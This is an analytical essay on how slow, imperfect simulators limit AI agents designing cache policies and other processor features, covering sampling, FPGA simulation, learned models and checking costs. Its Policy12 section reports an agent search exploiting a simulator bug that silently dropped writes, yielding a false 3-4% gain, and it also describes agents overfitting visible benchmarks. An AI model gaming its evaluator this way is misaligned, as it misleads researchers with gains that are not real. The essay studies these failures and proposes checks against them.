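The simplest way to shorten an evaluation is to simulate fewer instructions, which is how the search for Policy31 got its rounds down to one hour. Gonzalez and colleagues cut their single-core prefetcher runs from 200 million instructions to 60 million, and their multi-core runs from 50 million to 12.5 million. They couldn't shorten the runs much further because the caches start empty and the prefetchers start untrained. Even the 12.5-million-instruction runs needed a warm-up of 5 million instructions.

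Full validation catches gains that vanish on longer runs. But if the search discards a design because its advantage appears only after hundreds of millions of instructions, full validation can't recover it.

Sampling reduces this problem by simulating only selected instructions. SimPoint, which most of these studies use, divides a program's execution into intervals and groups those that run similar code. Researchers then simulate one interval from each group and weight its result by the group's size. Because the intervals are independent, different machines can simulate them at the same time. Sampling is therefore one of the few ways to shorten a round by adding machines.

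Two recent comparisons suggest that small tests can predict the results of full programs well. Cui and colleagues found that one modified processor lost 3.20% of its IPC on a set of small benchmarks and 3.28% on the full SPEC 2006 integer suite, which runs for 25 trillion instructions. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues report that gains on samples from SPEC 2017 correlated well with gains on the full programs for 36 processor designs. But the effects of the features they tested ranged from a loss of 1.7% to a gain of 34%. A sample that can distinguish designs this different may not distinguish two cache policies that are 1% apart.

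### Rejecting poor designs early

In ArchAgent v2's longest search, failed candidates that didn't compile used almost no simulator time, but those that compiled and performed badly took as long to simulate as good ones. If half of all candidates were poor and the first tenth of a simulation were enough to identify them, stopping them there would cut the average simulation time per candidate by 45%, so the same machines could test 1.8 times as many candidates. The search still wouldn't fit in more rounds, because good designs would need full evaluations.

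Rejecting designs early for low scores is risky, because a strict test might have removed the lower-scoring ancestors of ArchAgent v2's best design. A test that rejects only designs that break a fixed rule, such as the storage limit, is safer.

An early test saves time only if it rejects some features. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues tried 74 proposed features in a faster simulator before translating them into hardware code. They discarded any that reduced performance by more than 0.5%, which eliminated only one.

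### Simulation on reprogrammable chips

Gupta and colleagues suggest getting around ChampSim's slowness with hardware-accelerated simulators such as FireSim. FireSim runs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. It uses a processor's register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the detailed description from which engineers make a chip, to configure an FPGA to behave like that processor cycle by cycle. *Bridging Simulation and Silicon* (2025) gives FireSim's speed only as "MHz-level", meaning millions of cycles a second.

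In the BOOMerang experiments, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues ran the full SPEC 2017 integer suite, which has over 30 trillion instructions, on 36 designs in nearly 10,000 FPGA-hours. That works out to about 30 million instructions a second on each FPGA, roughly 1,300 times ChampSim's speed of 23,000. One run of the suite would take about a day on 12 FPGAs, compared with 41 years for ChampSim on a single core.

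But a search wouldn't run 1,300 times faster. FireSim can't use a policy written in C++ for ChampSim, so the agent would have to write RTL code, which is harder. Software must then convert each new design into an FPGA configuration, which can take hours. If this took five hours, the agent could complete only about 86 rounds in 18 days, compared with 432 using short ChampSim runs.

In return, each design would get a much longer test. One additional hour on one FPGA covers about 108 billion instructions, over a thousand times as many as Policy31's search simulated per program. FireSim therefore seems better suited to testing a few promising designs thoroughly than to screening thousands. Cui and colleagues outline a search that uses software simulation and FireSim in stages, but report no results from such a search.

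FPGAs also have limited space. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues combined their best features into three larger processors. The processor with 8 features fit on the FPGAs they rented, but the ones with 31 and 34 features did not, so they tested those two on samples in a software simulator.

### Learned performance models

A learned performance model predicts a simulator's result without simulating every cycle. *Concorde* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) combines simple formulas with a small neural network. For every few hundred instructions, a formula for each part of the processor estimates how fast the program could run if that part were the only limit. The network predicts the average cycles per instruction (the inverse of IPC) from the distributions of these estimates. It learned from a million simulated examples how the limits interact.

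Concorde's predictions differ from the simulator's results by about 2% on average, although 2.5% of the predictions are off by more than 10%. Concorde predicts the speed of a million-instruction stretch of a program in less than a millisecond, more than 100,000 times faster than simulating it. For programs of a billion instructions, Concorde samples stretches at random, and the average error rises to about 3.2%.

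These speeds exclude the preparation Concorde needs before it can make predictions for a new stretch of code, which takes as much processor time as simulating that stretch 7 to 107 times. The preparation is worthwhile for someone comparing many versions of a processor on the same programs. In one analysis, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues made over 143 million predictions in about an hour.

An agent that invents cache policies couldn't use Concorde in this way, because the model covers only 20 preset parameters, such as cache sizes and queue lengths, and a new policy isn't a setting of any of them. Concorde's 2% error is also larger than Policy31's 0.9% lead over Mockingjay. That alone doesn't rule out such models, because their errors may partly cancel in a comparison of two similar designs.

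In *On the Limits of Machine-Learned Ranking for Modern Microarchitectural Policies*, Zhang, Wadle and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned models can rank similar designs. They ran 29 SPEC 2006 traces in ChampSim with nine combinations of prefetchers and replacement policies, most of which used recent designs such as Berti and Mockingjay. They then trained four kinds of model to predict which of two combinations would be faster over a 500-instruction window.

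The baseline was a rule that ignores the program and always picks the combination that won more often in training. With ties excluded, the rule was right about 55.4% of the time and the best model 57.5%. Two of the four models did worse than the rule. One of those two had predicted the timing of 95.8% of instructions to within one cycle, so a low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Many of the differences were tiny, and in half of the comparisons without a tie, the two combinations were at most 25 cycles apart.

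A search only needs to rank designs over whole programs, which should be easier because errors in individual windows can cancel out. The best model ordered 71% of pairs correctly over whole programs, but it identified the full set of best combinations for only 9% of the programs. The models were more useful for larger hardware changes. Even over single windows, they got 77% to 88% of comparisons right when one of the two processors was much narrower than the other, meaning it could handle fewer instructions at once.

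Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because a policy's effect depends on information missing from the input, such as which blocks are already in the cache. This limit applies to models whose input is only a short stretch of instructions. A model that also tracked the cache could do better, but it would have to do part of the simulator's work. Zhang and colleagues also tested Concorde's neural network without the formulas that normally supply its input, so their results don't contradict the 2% error that Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues report.

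Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on simulations of each combination. An agent that did the same would have to simulate every new policy at length before it could predict the policy's speed.

### Whether agents can relieve the limit themselves

Agents can already write useful simulators. In BOOMerang, they started with a generic processor model in gem5, a widely used open-source simulator, and edited it until its instructions per cycle (IPC) were within 3% of a real processor design's on average. Architects can then test ideas in gem5 instead of simulating the RTL code, which is much slower. The agents adapted the simulator to a wider version of the processor in one iteration.

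However, the simulator slowed as it became more accurate, from a peak of about 335,000 simulated cycles a second to about 250,000. The agents' instructions and the score concerned accuracy, so nothing in the loop rewarded speed.

Making ChampSim faster looks like a good task for an agent because the result is easy to check. The new version must report exactly the same cycle counts as the original on every trace. A version four times faster would cut a one-hour round to 15 minutes, so 1,728 rounds would fit in 18 days instead of 432. But Gupta and colleagues want simulators that are "orders of magnitude faster", which ordinary code optimisation probably can't achieve.

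Agents could also make better use of each round. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues ran the same simulator-matching loop for two days with two language models:

| Model | Iterations | Average IPC error | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41 | 2.8% | $1,560 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 38 | 15.5% | $45 |

The stronger model achieved much more in nearly the same number of iterations. In earlier tests, however, the newer Claude Fable 5 and later versions of Opus 4 cost more than Opus 4.6 but didn't improve the simulator significantly more per iteration.

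Letting agents test their own work can also reduce the number of wasted rounds. Partway through the CHIA experiment, Cui and colleagues let the agent compile its simulator and run benchmarks of its choice before submitting a version. A much larger share of submissions then improved on the versions they were derived from. The average model cost per iteration was $19.84 when the agent used this tool and $5.89 when it didn't. The agent's tests are also simulations, so they save time only if short tests prevent longer ones.

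The drop from 202 iterations in 10.5 days to 41 in two days came from the better loop, the stronger model and a fresh start without earlier mistakes to undo, according to Hermida-Rivera and colleagues. The same proportional reduction would shorten Policy31's 18-day search to less than four days, but cache design may not benefit as much. An agent matching a simulator to a processor can compare the two step by step and see where they differ, whereas an agent designing a cache policy has no finished design to compare with and must simulate each new idea to find out whether it works.

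## Simulator accuracy and gains that are not real

A search needs scores that are cheap to compute and that reflect real improvements, as Dimitrios Skarlatos, a co-author of Agentic Architect, argued on Computer Architecture Today in May 2026. If part of an agent's gain exists only in the simulator, its research speedup comes out too high:

measured speedup = true speedup × (real gain + false gain) ÷ real gain

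If a third of Policy31's 0.9-point lead over Mockingjay were false, for example, the estimate of 3 to 5 would fall to between 2 and 3.3. Human designs can contain false gains too, and the ratio would stay the same if false gains made up an equal share of the human and agent totals. The agent's share is probably larger, and one of its early policies illustrates why.

### Policy12 and the lost writes

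When a program changes data, the processor writes the new value to a cache near the core and copies the changed block to a lower level when that cache evicts it. A changed block that arrives at the LLC normally takes a slot there, so the replacement policy has to evict another block.

A policy can also skip storing a block, which architects call bypassing. This is safe if the program has only read the block, because main memory still has a copy. If the program has changed the block, the hardware must write the new version to main memory, or the change will be lost.

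ChampSim has no code for passing on a write that bypasses the LLC. Its only protection against this was an assertion, which stops the program if a condition fails. Compilers commonly leave assertions out of optimised builds, and Gupta and colleagues needed an optimised build because the simulations were already slow. The simulator therefore lost any write that Policy12 bypassed.

| What happens to the write | Does another block have to leave the LLC? | When does main memory receive the write? |
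|---|---|---|
| The LLC stores it | yes, if the slots are full | later, when the LLC evicts it |
| It bypasses the LLC in real hardware | no | immediately |
| It bypassed the LLC in the optimised ChampSim | no | never |

Policy12 thus kept blocks that it would otherwise have evicted. It also removed traffic to main memory, so the remaining requests waited less. It appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% without prefetching and 4% with it. Gupta and colleagues call this a simulator escape, a high score that comes from an error in the simulator instead of a better design.

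Their estimate of research speedup would have been far higher if they had believed the score. They don't say how long the search for Policy12 took. If it took 18 days, a 4-point gain would be 0.22 points a day, or 13 to 22 times the human rate implied by their other figures.

The language model could have exploited the error without understanding it. Mockingjay already bypasses some blocks, so a small edit to similar code could extend bypassing to writes. The search keeps any code that scores well.

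### Why the simulator could not notice

Suppose a program writes 7 to an address and reads it back later. If a real machine lost the write, the read would return an old value, and the program would probably crash or print a wrong answer. In ChampSim, the trace fixes every later instruction and the simulator never computes the value the read returns, so losing the write only makes the run faster.

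People found the problem by inspecting the policy by hand, according to Reddi's 2026 post for SIGARCH, which runs Computer Architecture Today. The gain was also suspiciously large, well above recent leads, but a false gain of 0.9% would have looked like an ordinary success.

A single run of the finished Policy12 with assertions enabled would have caught the problem, because the run would have stopped at the first bypassed write. Replacing the assertion with an ordinary check that stays in optimised builds would be better still, because the search would then reject such policies before building on them.

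### Errors that people did not notice for years

Human researchers also get wrong results from faulty tools. Feliu, Perais and colleagues (2023), in *Rebasing Microarchitectural Research with Industry Traces*, found that a program for converting Qualcomm traces into ChampSim's format labelled some function calls as returns. Processors predict where a return will go by keeping a list of recent calls, so the wrong labels caused many mispredictions. This happened in 10 of the 50 workloads at the 2020 instruction prefetching championship, and the paper reports that the conversion problems affected the contest's final outcome.

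The converter also dropped many dependencies between instructions. Correcting all the errors changed IPC by more than 5% in 43 of 135 public traces. On average, the corrections for memory instructions raised IPC by 1.9% and those for branches lowered it by 5.3%, so the two kinds of error had partly cancelled out. The converter was built for studies of branches and instruction caches, where some of these errors matter little, but other researchers used its traces for more general work.

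The contestants presumably didn't know that the traces were wrong. An agent's search wouldn't detect the errors either, but it would test many more designs on those traces and keep any that happened to benefit from the errors.

### How far simulators are from real processors

A simulator can work as intended and still differ from real hardware, because its developers simplify some mechanisms and guess others. Several studies have measured the difference. *SimNet* (2021), a paper on a learned simulator, collects such measurements for gem5 and ZSim. *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis* (2024) compares gem5 with an Intel design. *Benchmarking for Single Feature Attribution with Microarchitecture Cliffs* (Zhen and Bao, 2026) compares a version of gem5 with the RTL code of XiangShan, an open-source processor.

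| Simulator | Compared with | Average error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gem5 | Fujitsu A64FX | 6.6% | *SimNet* |
| ZSim | Intel Westmere | 9.7% | *SimNet* |
| gem5 | Arm Cortex-A15 | 13% | *SimNet* |
| gem5 | Intel Skylake | 87% | *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis* |
| gem5 for XiangShan, before calibration | XiangShan's RTL | 18–28% | Zhen and Bao |
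| gem5 for XiangShan, after calibration | XiangShan's RTL | 4–10% | Zhen and Bao |

These studies used different programs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The 87% error comes from a paper that promotes a rival simulator and set up gem5 from reverse-engineered details of the chip. But even the smallest error against a real chip, 6.6%, is about seven times Policy31's lead. Industry also accepts errors of this size. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues cite a goal at the chip company Ampere Computing to get 90% of tests within 10% of the correct IPC.

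None of these figures is for ChampSim, which usually models a generic processor, so there is no particular chip to compare it with. Gober and colleagues designed it for ease of use and quick iteration. It also leaves out some effects by design. After mispredicting a branch, a real processor briefly runs instructions from the wrong path, and their memory requests change what the caches hold. An ordinary trace contains only the instructions on the correct path, so a simulation that uses one omits those requests.

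Caches may be a weak point for simulators in general. *CXL-DMSim* (2024) describes a simulator with an average error of only 3.4% and attributes much of that error to the cache model, especially when a program's data is one to four times the size of the last-level cache. Replacement policy is likely to matter for those same programs.

### When errors cancel

Architects have a reasonable reply. They compare two designs in the same simulator, so an error that affects both equally drops out:

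measured ratio = true ratio × (1 + error for new design) ÷ (1 + error for old design)

Suppose a new policy is really 1% faster and the simulator overstates the old policy's IPC by 10%.

| Error for old policy | Error for new policy | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | +10% | 1.0% |
| +10% | +11% | 1.9% |
| +10% | +9% | 0.1% |

A simulator error that affects two designs equally barely changes the comparison between them, even if the error is large, but a difference of one percentage point between their errors roughly doubles a 1% gain or erases it. The errors are probably mostly the same for two cache policies that differ in a few lines of code, so a 1% gain can be meaningful even in a simulator that is off by 10%.

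The errors stop cancelling when the new design depends on a mechanism that the simulator models badly. Zhen and Bao, for example, tested Store Set, a predictor of which reads must wait for earlier writes, on the video encoder h264ref. Before calibration, their simulator showed a 48.9% gain from Store Set. After they corrected two related mechanisms, the gain fell to 0.87%. The errors they report imply that the gain in the RTL was about 0.04%.

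Both corrected mechanisms affect what happens when a read runs too early, so presumably the uncalibrated simulator greatly overstated both the slowdown from such mistakes and the benefit of a predictor that prevents them. The simulator's overall accuracy did not reveal this problem. Its total error on h264ref rose after calibration because the earlier errors had partly cancelled each other out.

For a replacement policy, the comparable risks are in memory traffic and prefetching. Policy31's throttling responds to the miss rate, and another mechanism depends on which blocks a prefetcher could easily bring back. If ChampSim's simple prefetchers behave differently from a real chip's, the simulated results for Mockingjay and Policy31 could have different errors, and nobody has measured by how much.

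### Unrepresentative programs and missing costs

An accurate simulator can also produce misleading results if it runs the wrong programs. In the same simulator, Mockingjay gained 7.0% on SPEC 2006 and lost 9.5% on Google's traces. The mix of programs matters as well as the range. Blasberg and colleagues describe a set of 213 traces from five suites, which is much broader than the 19 programs used for Policy31, but 72 of the traces come from Ligra, a suite of graph-processing programs. If each trace counts equally, about a third of the score comes from graph processing, a far larger share than it makes up of the work on most computers.

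Other designs do raise IPC, but the gain in speed disappears when they are implemented as circuits. A processor's speed is its IPC multiplied by its clock frequency, and the slowest path through its circuits (the critical path) limits that frequency. A design that raises IPC by 2% and lengthens the critical path by 5% makes the processor about 3% slower, since 1.02/1.05 ≈ 0.97.

Of the 72 translated features for which Hermida-Rivera and colleagues had timing results, only 20 made the processor faster once they counted the critical path. One feature raised IPC by 0.08% but lengthened the critical path by 244%. Replacement policies are probably less affected by this problem, because the LLC can choose a block to evict while it waits for main memory. They still take up area and use power, and ChampSim measures neither.

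### Why thousands of trials favour false gains

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate also tends to keep the luckiest one. Luck here means that a policy happens to suit the test programs better than it suits programs in general, since the simulations have no random noise. Suppose this luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The table shows the average score of the highest-scoring candidate when no candidate is really better than the seed design, and when real quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

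| Candidates tried | Best score if no candidate is really better | Best score if quality varies too | Real part of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 0.69 |

With 1,000 candidates, luck alone produces a lead of nearly one point, slightly more than Policy31's. When the candidates also differ in quality, trying more of them does find better designs, but half of the winner's score is still luck. An architect who tries 50 variants also overestimates the best one, but by less. In the last two columns, the agent's measured lead over the architect is 0.42 points, but its true lead is 0.21.

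Policy31's lead may still be real. The 0.3 in the example is invented, and the policy improved fairly evenly across programs, which is less likely to happen by luck. The example also treats candidates as independent, but candidates in an evolutionary search share ancestors. This reduces the number of separate chances for a lucky result, though the search can also accumulate luck because each round builds on the last round's lucky winners.

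Simulator escapes are rarer but produce larger false gains. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a simulator error worth three points. An architect who tries 20 variants has a 2% chance of finding such a candidate and would probably investigate it, while a search that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. The faulty candidate then gets the best score and becomes a favoured parent. Later candidates inherit the exploit, so the search spends its remaining time on unusable designs.

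### Checks outside the search

Researchers usually guard against lucky results by testing on held-out programs. *Why Do Prefetchers Fail?* (2026), a study of prefetchers designed by agents, kept all eleven memory-intensive traces from one SPEC 2017 suite out of the design process. The agents saw 21 traces from SPEC 2006 and only the nine compute-bound traces from the SPEC 2017 suite. This is a harder test than holding back a few programs at random, because the held-out traces are of a different kind from the ones the agents saw.

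Hermida-Rivera and colleagues ran such a test while their agents were adjusting gem5 to match a processor design. The agents saw results for 36 small benchmarks, and the researchers kept another 42 hidden. Accuracy on the visible benchmarks kept improving while accuracy on the hidden ones soon levelled off, which showed that the agents were overfitting. Adding 50 benchmarks that agents had written to expose mismatches didn't help. The hidden results improved substantially only after the researchers gave the agents 22 longer and more varied programs.

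Held-out programs lose their value if researchers repeatedly use them to choose between designs. Testing on them also wouldn't have exposed the error in Policy12, since losing writes can speed up almost any program that writes a lot of data. To find that kind of error, researchers have to use a different simulator or inspect the design itself.

| Check | Errors in the simulator's code | Differences from real hardware | Unrepresentative programs | Missing costs |
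|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out programs | rarely | no | yes, if they are varied | no |
| Second simulator | usually | partly | no | no |
| RTL simulation | usually | mostly | only if it runs other programs | yes, with chip-design tools |
| Automatic storage check | no | no | no | storage only |
| Ablation | sometimes | no | no | shows which parts add little |

A second simulator is useful because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. gem5 can run the program itself instead of a recording, with real data in its caches, so a lost write could show up as wrong program output. Someone has to rewrite the policy for gem5, though, and if the two simulators' results differ on a 1% gain, the difference doesn't show which is right.

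Simulating the RTL is a stricter test still. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues found bugs in 35 of their 73 translated features as they ran increasingly large programs on them. Two of the 26 distinct bugs were in the original processor and had gone unnoticed. But the rest of the simulated system can be unrealistic even when the core is detailed. When the same group measured the processor's IPC to match it with gem5's, they paired the RTL with an idealised, fast main memory. That setup would be a poor test of a replacement policy, which helps by avoiding slow memory accesses.

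The storage checks that Gonzalez and colleagues built into their search enforce one rule early and with little computation. Gupta and colleagues used ablation on Policy31 to test whether the supposed mechanism causes the gain. Ablating Policy12 would have been revealing, because switching off write bypassing should have removed most of its lead, and an architect would then have asked why skipping writes helped so much.

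### Reddi's proposed record

Readers of a paper can't judge how much luck to expect if they see only the winning design. A 0.9-point lead means more after 10 attempts than after 10,000. The record that Reddi proposes in the SIGARCH post would tell them more. It could take the form of a one-page "design-loop card" with four kinds of information. Most of the card for Policy31 can be filled in from the published paper:

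| Part of the record | What it covers | Policy31 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | what the agent could see and change | the whole policy; 19 programs; up to 48 KB of storage |
| Feedback | how much simulator feedback the search used, and how | IPC on up to 100 million instructions per program for 18 days; number of candidates not given |
| Evidence and failures | support for the result, and rejected designs with reasons | billion-instruction runs and an ablation; Policy12, from earlier experiments, rejected for losing writes |
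| Decision | who could reject a design, who chose the final one, and what would overturn the result | researchers checked the design by hand; no stated result that would overturn it |

A reader would need the missing number of candidates to repeat the calculation about luck. For Policy12, Reddi would also preserve the build settings and the test that disqualified it, so other groups could run the same test on their own designs.

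Reddi wants papers to give more detail when the agent made more of the decisions. A paper in which AI only wrote code for a person's idea would need little more than the usual disclosure. If the agent chose the programs or decided when to stop, the paper should explain how it did so.

Reddi acknowledges that authors can leave an embarrassing failure out of the record, and that reviewers can't rerun the search to catch the omission, particularly when the search relied on a commercial model that has since changed. Reddi therefore also proposes a check outside the search. The record would have helped other groups learn from Policy12, but it wouldn't have revealed the error.

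### Checking time and research speedup

Checking takes people's time, and a false result costs more than the time spent rejecting it. Somebody still has to produce a real one. The relevant figure is therefore the time per gain that survives checking. Suppose a search takes 18 days, as it did for Policy31, and people need 5 days to check each finished design:

| What happens | Days per real gain | Research speedup |
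|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks, and every design is real | 18 | 3–5 |
| Half of the designs fail; people check others from the same search | 28 | 1.9–3.2 |
| Half of the designs fail; each failure requires a new search | 46 | 1.2–2.0 |
| One in ten fails; each failure requires a new search | 26 | 2.1–3.5 |

The 5 days and the failure rates are assumptions, since Gupta and colleagues report neither. The second row applies when a search leaves several independent finalists. The third row is more likely after an escape like Policy12's, because the best designs may all descend from the faulty one. The last row shows the possible benefit of automatic checks inside the loop. Cutting the failure rate from a half to a tenth nearly doubles the research speedup, even though the search runs no faster.

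A fair comparison counts the time spent checking both human and AI-generated designs. But people who wrote a policy already know why each part is there, so they should need less time to check it than people examining up to 1,000 lines of generated code.

Checking also takes up a larger share of the total time as searches get faster. If every design passed, a search ten times faster would cut the total from 23 days to 6.8, a speedup of only 3.4 times, and people would spend most of those 6.8 days checking. Language models can do some of the checking, but Reddi warns that an automated judge may have the same blind spots as the system it reviews.

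## Which parts of an architect's work agents can do

A speedup applies only to the steps the agent performs, which for Policy31 were mainly the search. If the search takes four months of a year-long project, an agent that searches four times faster shortens the project to nine months, a speedup of 1.33.

Three studies from 2026 tested agents on more of the work. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues) gave agents 20 design tasks and progressively removed help. *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo) hid the meaning of a design problem from an agent to test whether it had been using knowledge of hardware. The paper calls its system AutoTuring. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam) described Gauntlet, a set of language-model pipelines that propose solutions to the problems in recent papers.

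| Step | Example for a cache policy | Who did it for Policy31 | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | deciding that LLC evictions are worth improving | people | none of the three |
| Studying workloads | finding out how programs reuse their data | people | ArchEval |
| Inventing a mechanism | counting how often each block gets used | agent | Gauntlet, ArchEval |
| Building the experiment | connecting the policy, simulator, traces and score | people | ArchEval, Gauntlet |
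| Predicting | estimating a policy's gain before simulating it | nobody | ArchEval |
| Searching | simulating variants and keeping the better ones | agent | ArchEval, AutoTuring |
| Judging | deciding whether a gain is real and worth its hardware | people | Gauntlet |

### Designing with less and less help

Wang and colleagues, at Harvard and MIT, built their tasks on eight simulators. Six tasks use ChampSim and ask for branch predictors, replacement policies or prefetchers. The others concern memory systems, AI accelerators and the networks that connect AI chips. Agents attempted every task at three levels of support:

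- With a prepared experiment, the agent edits one or a few files, and the simulator scores up to 5 or 10 versions.
- With only the simulator's source code, the agent sets up its own experiments and gets one official score.
- With no simulator, the agent gets a description of the workload and some samples. It has to write its own performance model and submit a single design.

The table shows each agent's average performance relative to the baseline designs, where 1.00 means equal. The percentages are the share of tasks on which the agent beat the baseline. The last column is calculated from the results for individual tasks and leaves out five tasks about networks.

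| Agent | Prepared experiment | Source code only | No simulator | No simulator, without the network tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 1.74 (85%) | 1.88 (95%) | 1.21 (65%) | 1.37 (67%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 (85%) | 1.90 (85%) | 0.61 (25%) | 1.28 (33%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 (85%) | 1.32 (60%) | 0.72 (35%) | 1.27 (40%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (60%) | 0.73 (35%) | 0.45 (30%) | 0.89 (40%) |

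When given a prepared experiment, all four agents matched or beat the baselines on average. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to speed up an operation that adds up numbers held by eight chips connected in a ring. Its first design took 15,775 cycles. It then tried an algorithm with fewer steps, which took 64,772 cycles because the data had to travel further around the ring. It went back to the first algorithm, split the data into smaller pieces so that transfers could overlap, and reached 10,188 cycles.

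These gains are much larger than Policy31's 0.9%, but the baselines are also much weaker. Most are simulator defaults or simple reference designs, and only one comes from a published paper. Wang and colleagues didn't give the tasks to human architects either, so the results can't be used to calculate a research speedup.

Without a simulator, only GPT-5.5 stayed above the baselines on average. The other three agents declined mostly because of the five network tasks. All three chose the ring algorithm for every network task, and 14 of their 15 designs were between 6 and 50 times slower than the baseline. Without those tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma average well above the baseline, but they still failed to beat it on most of the remaining tasks. The averages also exclude designs that didn't work.

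On the six ChampSim tasks, which are closest to the work on Policy31, GPT-5.5's designs were about 2% better than the baselines without a simulator. The other agents' designs were roughly 9% to 13% worse.

All four agents lost to LRU in the cache replacement task, but this is less damning than it sounds. The task allowed 256 bytes of storage for a cache of 32,768 blocks, which is one bit for each group of 16 blocks. LRU normally needs four bits per block, or 16 KB in total, 64 times the limit. The agents' policies achieved 91% to 97% of LRU's IPC. (A policy that evicts blocks at random needs hardly any storage and might have done as well.)

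Wang and colleagues ran each agent once per task and level, and they call their results preliminary. Stronger models have come out since July, so current agents can probably do more than the results show.

### Building the experiment

GPT-5.5 did better on average with only the source code than with a prepared experiment. The prepared experiment limited how many versions it could score, but with the source code it could write its own tests and run them without limit. On one accelerator task, it did no better than the baseline with the prepared experiment. When given only the source code, it wrote a script that tried many configurations and found one 18.75 times better than the baseline.

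That single result raises GPT-5.5's average over 20 tasks by about 16%. If GPT-5.5 had only matched the baseline on that task again, its average would have dropped from 1.88 to 1.62, below the 1.74 it averaged with a prepared experiment. But it also did better with the source code on 65% of the tasks, so the advantage isn't only due to one lucky configuration.

The weaker agents used the simulator less. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran it before its first submission in 60% of tasks, Gemma in 30% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 15%. In the branch prediction task, Gemma and Flash-Lite couldn't get ChampSim to finish a run, so both wrote down estimates of the improvement, labelled as such, instead of measurements.

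Sankaralingam, of NVIDIA and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports much better results on a narrower part of this step. Claude received the ChampSim code and papers describing nine techniques for branch prediction, cache replacement and prefetching. It added all nine to the simulator in 10 to 20 minutes each. Sankaralingam estimates that a PhD student would traditionally take three months to implement one mechanism. Assuming 160 working hours a month, doing it in 15 minutes is 1,920 times faster.

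This could save architects a lot of time if the implementations are correct. Sankaralingam says all nine are and mentions functional tests, but doesn't report whether the implementations reproduced the gains in the original papers. That matters because a replacement policy with a small mistake usually still runs but scores a little lower. An architect who compares a new design with a faulty copy of an old one will overestimate the new design's lead.

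### Studying workloads and predicting performance

For 17 of the tasks without a simulator, agents had to write an analysis of the workload before designing anything. GPT-5.5 always wrote one. It based 82% of its analyses on measurements of the workload, and 94% of its designs followed from its analyses. The other agents based between 29% and 53% of their analyses on measurements. These percentages are rough, because Wang and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models tested, to classify the analyses and designs.

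The network tasks provide a test that doesn't need a judge, because they differ mainly in how the chips exchange data. GPT-5.5 changed its algorithm to suit the exchange pattern, while the other agents always submitted the ring algorithm. But for a pattern called all-gather, GPT-5.5's design was nearly seven times slower than the baseline, while Gemma's ring design beat the baseline by 79%.

Agents were worst at predicting how well their designs would perform. GPT-5.5's predictions for its own designs had a median error of 93%, and 65% of them were too optimistic. For a memory controller, it predicted its design would transfer 41.8 GB a second and the baseline 38.6. In simulation, the design was slower than the baseline, transferring 62.9 GB a second compared with 72.5.

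An architect can work with inaccurate predictions as long as they put designs in the right order. Wang and colleagues therefore took several designs that an agent had saved and compared the order its performance model gave them with the simulator's. They used a standard measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

For example, a model that correctly orders five of the six pairs among four designs scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. GPT-5.5's median score was 0.20, which corresponds to getting 60% of pairs right, when guessing would get 50%. Its model of first-level prefetchers ranked the designs perfectly, but its model of cache hierarchies reversed the correct order.

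GPT-5.5 passed this check, which required a τ of at least 0.6, on 3 of the 20 tasks, which is the 15% pass rate that Wang and colleagues report. Only nine tasks produced enough evidence for a comparison, and GPT-5.5 failed six of them. The other 11 counted as failures because no comparison was possible, in most cases because too few of GPT-5.5's alternative designs ran in the simulator.

A newer model has done much better on a narrower prediction task. In *PerfReasoning*, Zhao, Sankaralingam and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a program that calculates how much memory traffic and storage an AI accelerator needs for operations such as matrix multiplication. On 216 test cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were right 85% to 88% of the time at most settings, while every other model averaged below 45%.

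The task is easier in one important way, because the answer follows exactly from the sizes of the data blocks and the order of the calculations. No comparable formula gives the IPC of a new cache policy. The study also shows how much models depend on feedback. When Zhao and colleagues let them revise their programs up to three times without test results, the average pass rate rose only from 14.0% to 16.7%.

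### How much hardware knowledge helps a search

An agent with a simulator might improve a design without understanding it, by changing numbers and keeping whatever works. Sharan and colleagues at Microsoft Research designed AutoTuring to separate this kind of search from architectural reasoning. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose 15 parameters of an AI accelerator, such as the number of cores and the cache sizes, to run nine matrix multiplications as fast as possible within a fixed chip area.

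The problem had two versions, with the same possible designs and the same simulator. In one, the agent saw the parameters' real names. In the other, it saw 15 variables called x0 to x14, each between 0 and 1, and the simulator's feedback also had anonymous labels. Some runs included a critic, a second agent that read the results so far and suggested where to search next.

| Parameters | Critic | Best time in any run (µs) | Average of each run's best time (µs) | Simulator calls per run |
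|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | no | 709.9 | 718.9 | 58 |
| Named | yes | 713.8 | 744.2 | 128 |
| Anonymous | no | 750.1 | 819.9 | 194 |
| Anonymous | yes | 719.3 | 781.0 | 151 |

Without a critic, the agent with named parameters found designs that were 12.3% faster on average (718.9 against 819.9 µs) and made 70.1% fewer simulator calls (58 against 194). If simulation takes up most of the time, that makes the search 3.3 times faster. Knowing what the parameters mean could therefore save a lot of time when each simulation takes hours. But Sharan and colleagues let each agent decide when to stop, so the comparison doesn't show how many calls each would have needed to reach the same design.

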